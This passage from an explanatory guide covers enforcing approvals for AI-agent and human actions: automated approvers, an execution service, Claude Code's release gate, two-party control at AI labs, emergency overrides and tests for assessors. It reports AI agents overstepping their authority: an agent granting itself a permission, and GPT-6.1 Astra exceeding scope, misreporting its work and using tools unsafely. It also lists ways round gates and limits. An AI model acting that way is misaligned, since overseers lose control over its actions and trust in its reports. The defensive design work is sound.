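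A company can make some of those decisions in advance. An administrator who lets Copilot approve documentation changes has accepted the risk of all such changes, just as someone accepts the risk of a nightly backup schedule. This is a real decision by an accountable person if the category is narrow enough for the administrator to know the worst that could happen. "Anything the model classifies as safe" is too broad, because the administrator can't tell what it will include.

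### Which decisions to hand over

An AI system is a reasonable approver for actions that otherwise need no permission, whether or not someone is notified. It can only add a chance of catching a mistake, and a wrong refusal usually means one retry. It is also reasonable for routine merges if tests cover the code, the pipeline can undo the change and the author can't alter the reviewer's instructions.

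It is safer to let the automated approver reject elevated actions but not approve them. It can send back a request with the wrong database or a missing dry run before Chen sees it, which saves Chen time. It shouldn't count as the independent approver when one is required, or as either approver when two are. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

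The page should hide the automated verdict until Chen has saved a decisive fact and the grounds for refusal. Otherwise, Chen will probably check less after seeing "AI review: passed", as people did when they could see a colleague's marks.

Auto mode also has hard deny rules, which block an action even when the user requests it, and organisations can add their own. A rule against bulk deletion in production would stop Asha's agent from running the script in auto mode, making the request more likely to go to Chen. Asha could still leave auto mode or run the command herself, so the rule works only if her account can't delete the records either.

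An automated approver needs regular testing because its maker keeps changing it. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic improved the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that tests its human approvers with planted faulty requests can give the same requests to the automated approver after each update. The approval record should include the model version and the exact policy text, if the maker discloses them.

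At a company with only one engineer, the realistic alternative to an automated approver may be no second check at all. An approver that catches most dangerous commands would help that engineer a good deal, but it still wouldn't be a second party, because the engineer controls its settings and can switch it off.

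## Enforcing the approval when the action runs

An approval by itself changes nothing on the live system, whether a person or a model gives it. If Asha's account can delete customer records, she can run the script before Chen answers, after Chen refuses, or with a different cutoff date. A program has to check each request before it reaches the database and block any action that doesn't match an approval. In the example company, that program is the database maintenance service, which Chen's record names as the executor.

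### Seven steps from record to result

The service carries out these steps in order. If one fails, or the service can't complete it, the run stops.

1. *Fetch the record.* Asha's agent sends an approval number and the proposed action. The service looks up the record in a store that neither Asha nor the agent can write to.
2. *Check the approver.* Chen must be independent of the request and still have authority over the data, and the rules must allow a single approver for this class of action.
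3. *Compare the effect.* The service fills in every value of the action it is about to run and compares its digest with the one Chen approved.
4. *Check expiry and drift.* Drift is a difference between the system as it was when Chen approved and as it is now, so the service has to query the live database again.
5. *Use up the approval.* The service marks the approval as used, in one indivisible step, so that two copies of the service can't both claim it.
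6. *Execute.* The service logs in to the database with a credential that Asha and her agent don't hold.
7. *Record the outcome.* The service copies the result from the database's own log. It also logs every refusal.

The credential in step 6 matters most, because an agent that can reach the database directly can skip the other steps. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an agent built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the permission itself, although nobody had told it to.

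Several products now keep credentials away from agents. Hypr says its AgentPass holds them in a gateway and gives agents short-lived tokens for particular tools, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. So far, the software can block traffic only on macOS, and on Windows 11 it mainly reports what agents do. The OpenClaw project, which makes a system for running agents, similarly claims to separate its trusted gateway from the process that carries out an agent's actions.

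The service should also accept as few kinds of command as possible. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, compares ways to let a program update a web server's settings. An ordinary remote login would work, but it would also let the program stop the server permanently or read its data. A small receiver that accepts only a settings file removes those powers and produces a clearer log. Likewise, Asha's agent should be able to ask for "the deletion under this approval" but not to send its own queries.

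They also suggest a separate rate limiter. Each machine must receive a signal from it before changing anything. Because the limiter is separate, a bug in the main program is unlikely to affect it. Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Limited to one site a minute, it would have deleted about 75 before staff connected the script with the first complaint.

If the service uses up the approval before the run and then crashes before deleting anything, Asha has to get a new approval. Using it up after the run is worse, since a crash just after the deletion would leave the approval valid for a second deletion.

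Sometimes the run succeeds but the reply gets lost, and the agent retries. Biometric Update recommends that an identical retry from the same caller return the original tracking number without creating another request. A retry of the deletion should report on the first run and never start a second.

### When the count comes back as 2.6 million

In the completed record, the run went to plan. Suppose instead that the service's new count at 14:10 finds 2.6 million rows. Chen approved 1.8 million with a 5% tolerance, so any count above 1,890,000 voids the approval. Every other check passes. The digest matches because the command hasn't changed, and the approval doesn't expire for almost three hours.

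The service stops before deleting anything, voids the approval and sends both counts to Chen and Asha. The cutoff is a fixed date, so another 800,000 records can't have become old enough to delete in the 90 minutes since the dry run. Somebody may have imported customers with their original dates, or a repair job may have rewritten the date column.

Chen has to decide again, and much of the earlier evidence no longer applies. The practice restore took 50 minutes, but restoring 2.6 million rows at the same speed would take about 72. The legal team drew up its list before the extra records appeared. If the extra records are expired too, Chen can approve a new request with a new dry run. If a colleague reverses the import and the count falls back to 1.8 million, the old approval should stay void, because reversing an import can damage records.

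A request's inputs can change after approval, just as the live system can. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Even a five-minute expiry wouldn't have caught the change, because the approval would still have been valid.

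The count can also change between the check and the deletion. For a small job, the database can check the count and delete the rows in one transaction, which either completes fully or changes nothing. A deletion in batches takes longer, so the service should keep a running total and stop at 1,890,000 rows. That limits the damage, and the deleted rows can be restored from the holding table.

How much to tell the agent is less clear. Barrett and colleagues would give trusted callers some help when a request is refused, but warn that too much detail lets people work out the policy and craft requests to get around it. An agent that learns the limit is 1,890,000 might split the job into two runs of 1.3 million to get the work done. It needs to know only that the approval is void and that Chen must decide.

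### Anthropic's release gate for Claude Code

Anthropic has published a sample gate that enforces part of this sequence when Claude Code releases software. It uses a hook, a script that runs before Claude acts and can allow the action, block it, or ask the person running the session. The example is an insurer's customer portal, which has a separate deployment server for each environment.

| Where Claude wants to release | What the gate does |
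|---|---|
| Development | Allows it |
| Staging | Asks the person running the session; allows it without asking when the automated pipeline releases from the main branch |
| Production | Blocks it until the release manager has approved a change ticket for that exact version |
| Anywhere else | Blocks it until someone adds a rule |

To release to production, Claude must give the script a ticket number and a commit identifier. The script looks up the ticket in the company's change system and allows the release only if the ticket is marked "approved" and lists the same commit. Claude therefore can't use a ticket for commit 4f2c9e1 to release the next commit. If the script refuses, it gives Claude the reason and instructions for opening a ticket, which Claude can pass on to the user.

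The staging question is a weaker control because the person who answers it is usually the one who asked for the release. It catches unintended releases but doesn't require a second person to approve them. On the pipeline, Anthropic treats the approved merge as the approval, as teams that practise continuous deployment do.

If the script can't start or takes too long, Claude Code blocks the release. The sample script can't start on Windows without a Linux layer, so every release from such a machine fails. That is inconvenient, but if releases went through whenever the script failed, someone could easily bypass the check by breaking the script.

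The sample checks fewer things than the maintenance service. It reads the approver's name but doesn't compare it with the requester's, and it doesn't check an expiry date or mark the ticket as used. Suppose the release manager approves a version, the team finds a fault and rolls it back, and a week later Claude releases the same version again with the same ticket. The script would allow the second release unless the change system had closed the ticket.

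Anthropic lists three limits of its own:

- An engineer can set by hand the value that tells the script a staging release comes from the main branch. This only skips a question the engineer would have answered anyway.
- The script recognises each environment by the name of its server, and whoever adds a server chooses the name. A server called "deploy-dev" could point at production.
- The script runs in the engineer's own session, and an engineer who alters that session can change the script's answer, even to allow a production release.

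For the second limit, Anthropic advises having the production server check the ticket as well. This also addresses the third, because all three limits arise from running the check on the requester's side. An engineer can control what happens on that side, and another agent or a command typed by hand may never pass through the gate. Every release has to reach the production server, so a refusal there can't be avoided. The earlier check is still useful because it stops honest mistakes sooner and shows the agent what to do next.

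Company-wide settings make the gate harder to switch off. An engineer can disable a hook in the project's settings file, but not one that an administrator puts in managed settings. But engineers can bypass settings sent from Anthropic's admin console if they use a device the company doesn't manage. And if the console sets any policy, Claude Code by default ignores most of the settings installed by the company's device management, without a warning, so an administrator who makes a minor change in the console could turn off the release gate by accident.

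By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the machine, including the files where engineers keep keys for cloud services. Anthropic's sample settings block access to two such locations and remove one named secret from the commands' environment. A company with other credentials on its laptops would have to add them to the settings.

### An agent's own view of its authority

OpenAI's experience in September 2026 is a reason to enforce approvals rather than rely on an agent to know what it may do. The company shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal account that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model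 "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

In some tests the model also misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also used external tools when doing so was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain described a trade-off between the two. That is plausible, since an agent that has learned to work around obstacles may treat a missing permission like any other obstacle.

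The reports don't give failure rates, and OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it isn't clear how often the model overstepped. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better at staying within its authorised scope than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But Mint reports that in different simulations, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.

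A company that updates the model behind its agent therefore can't assume that the new model will stay within limits as well as the old one did. The maintenance service doesn't rely on the agent to report whether it has permission or what the outcome was.

### Approving a session

Some work can't wait for a separate approval of each action. An engineer repairing a corrupted database, for example, doesn't know in advance which commands they will need. In such cases, the company can grant temporary elevated access, which permits everything the engineer does during a session.

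Suppose Ben needs to write to the live customer database. He requests only that permission for two hours and gives the number of the incident he is working on. A colleague with authority over the database approves. The system grants the permission, logs what Ben does, and removes the permission when the time is up. The system should also close any connection he still has open, because otherwise a session he starts in the last minute could run all night.

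Barrett and colleagues call the second person's approval multi-party authorisation. At Google it can cover either a role or a single narrow operation, and they prefer the narrow kind where possible because the approver can be much more confident about what they are authorising. Whoever approves Ben's two hours of database access permits every command the database accepts from him. The approver can't assess those commands, so the useful questions are whether the incident is real, whether read access would be enough, and what the worst typing error could destroy.

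Session logs also have limits. An entry that Ben opened a session doesn't show what he did there, and a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record commands. Even a complete transcript can be hard to follow. Where the risk justifies it, Barrett and colleagues suggest routing the session through a closely monitored intermediate machine, where each command may need a colleague's approval. Ben would then need approval for single actions again, but he would get it much faster.

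Google records the reason for an access as a structured ticket or case number, which a program can check in a way it couldn't check free text such as "investigating an issue". If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that those details belong to the customer who opened the case.

Requiring a second person's approval doesn't help much if an attacker controls both people's computers, which is a realistic danger when a company manages all its laptops the same way. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues describe also asking the requester to confirm on a specially secured phone. This protects against an attacker who has broken into many workstations, but not against a dishonest requester, who would just confirm. The colleague's approval protects against a dishonest requester, so the two controls work best together.

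### Two-party control at AI laboratories

AI companies have a strong reason to control sessions, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical environments, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic said at the time that it was still putting this in place.

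Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a working system for access to model weights. An employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. The description covers a narrower area than the 2023 recommendation, although Anthropic may use similar controls elsewhere.

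Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as people who already have access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. These are the people who use the two-party system, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the system would stop a determined employee with a careless or complicit colleague. It makes the narrower claim that the system makes a single hijacked account less likely to expose the weights, which seems reasonable.

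Outside checks of these controls are limited. Anthropic says third parties audited its initial design and suggested important improvements, and that several of its security certifications required audits. It doesn't report any test in which an outsider tried to get weights without a second approval. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work, so some ways around the controls still existed in May 2025.

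OpenAI's statements from 2026 concern other safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an evaluation that can block internal use, but it doesn't mention requiring a second person to approve staff access. OpenAI may have such a rule, but nobody can assess it from the published claims.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will mostly study the models' alignment and how well OpenAI monitors the models. None of the four assignments the article describes covers how staff get access to model weights.

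The terms also limit what the assessors can establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them access like that of an employee, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which employees the assessors from Apollo Research speak to and can withhold information from them for security reasons.

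*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish a finding that rests only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say when OpenAI refuses. This right is useful for any outside assessor because it lets readers distinguish a control that passed from one that nobody could test.

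### Emergency override

An override lets someone act without prior approval when waiting would be dangerous. Suppose a faulty job starts sending customers each other's invoices at three in the morning. Ben is on call and could stop it, but the rules require approval and no approver answers.

Barrett and colleagues report that Google's override, called "breakglass", bypasses the authorisation system completely, because people may need it when that system has failed and is refusing everyone. Generally, only the engineers responsible for keeping the service running may use it, and for one kind of breakglass they must be in specific rooms with extra physical security. Google monitors every use closely, and the teams that run live services test the mechanism regularly to make sure it works when they need it.

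Ben's problem is smaller, since the approval system is working and only the approver is missing. The company can give him an override that skips the approver and keeps everything else. The maintenance service still checks the target, uses its own credential and records the outcome. Such an override should work as follows:

- *Who.* Only the people on call that night can use it, each under their own account. An agent can't use it or ask for it on Ben's behalf.
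- *Alert.* The system messages Chen and the security team at the moment Ben invokes it, and Ben can't switch the message off.
- *Scope.* Ben may stop that job and nothing else, and the permission ends after 30 minutes.
- *Review.* Somebody other than Ben examines what he did by the end of the next working day. If nobody does, Ben's manager hears about it, and the override stays open in the log.

The company should exclude actions from the emergency override if delaying them would do little harm. Deleting Chen's expired records can wait until morning, so no emergency justifies doing it without approval. Stopping a job is much easier to undo than deleting data, and an override that only allows stopping things will cover many real emergencies.

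The reviewer has to understand the action and have no stake in approving it. A Google team might review last week's overrides at its weekly meeting. Teammates can notice when a colleague keeps opening something the work doesn't require. A central security team looks for break-ins instead, because an attacker who moves from team to team may leave only one or two odd events in each.

Overrides easily become routine. At the example company's rate of twelve elevated requests a day, engineers make about 240 in a month of 20 working days. Two overrides on top of that would be unremarkable, but 40 would mean that one elevated action in seven avoids approval. The pattern can be more revealing than the total:

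- the same task appears again and again;
- people use the override during office hours, while approvers are available;
- nobody asked for a normal approval first;
- the reasons are identical or say only "urgent";
- reviews are late, or every review takes a minute and finds nothing.

Barrett and colleagues take repeated use for one task as a sign that the normal tools lack a safe way to do it. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is cheating. If Ben has to stop the same faulty job every week, the company should approve that one action in advance or, preferably, fix the job.

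### Four tests for an assessor

An assessor can learn more from a day of trying to break the rules than from reading them. The attempts should use a harmless target on the live system, such as a table the company creates for the test, and someone in charge of that system has to agree beforehand. The assessor should first run a correct action with a valid approval. If that fails, the executor may be refusing everything, so later refusals would not show that it enforces the rules.

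| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a self-approval | The approval service refuses to store it, the executor refuses to run the action, and the log shows the attempt | The action runs, or only the web page objects |
| Alter an approved action | The executor reports a mismatch and requires a new decision | The altered action runs, or the old approval moves to the new version |
| Reuse an expired approval | The executor refuses because of the expiry | The action runs, or someone can extend the time without the approver |
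| Trace ten live changes back to their records | Every elevated change has an earlier approval that matches it, or an override with a completed review | A change has no record, a later one, or one too vague to match |

To test self-approval, the assessor should act as Asha and try to approve her own request from her account, then through her agent, then through a second agent with a separate account. A system that compares only names will refuse the first attempt and may accept the third. The assessor should also repeat each refused attempt by another route, such as a direct call to the approval service or an ordinary database program. The company fails the test if the database accepts Asha's own login for the deletion, even if the approval page works correctly.

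In the second test, the assessor changes the retention period, the database and the commit, one at a time. A refusal counts only if that change caused it, since a typing mistake in the altered command would also stop it from running. The assessor checks for drift in the same way, by adding rows to the test table after the approval until the count exceeds the tolerance. Tsipursky suggests a version that tests people, in which an agent makes a convincing purchase request and then quietly alters an important term. The company can measure how many employees notice.

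The third test needs two attempts, one with an expired approval and one with an unexpired approval already used for a run. A system that rejects the expired approval can still accept the reused one, as Anthropic's sample gate might.

An assessor has to trace from changes in the live system back to their approvals, because starting from approvals would miss any change that nobody approved. It is better to choose ten elevated changes at random from the records generated by the database, the deployment tool and the permission system. Each change must have an earlier approval that describes the same effect. A change fails if its approval record contains only "LGTM, approved".

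Log entries may be missing because the software didn't record them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code builds from before mid-November 2026 leave no record when a managed hook refuses a direct tool call, so an empty list of refusals from those builds doesn't show that nobody attempted a forbidden call.

A random sample of ten changes is enough to find a widespread problem but not to rule out a smaller one. If one elevated change in ten has no approval, the sample will miss the problem 35% of the time. If all ten pass, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of changes lack a proper record. Lowering that figure to below 5% requires 59 changes without a failure. Even one failure deserves close attention because it shows a route to the live system that the approvals don't cover, and the assessor should find out who else can use it.

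The first three tests can run automatically. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing down what each job needs to do, listing attempts such as a bulk read or bulk deletion with their expected results, and running these attempts before any change to code or access rules. If a change weakened the self-approval rule, a company that did this would find out before the change reached the live system.
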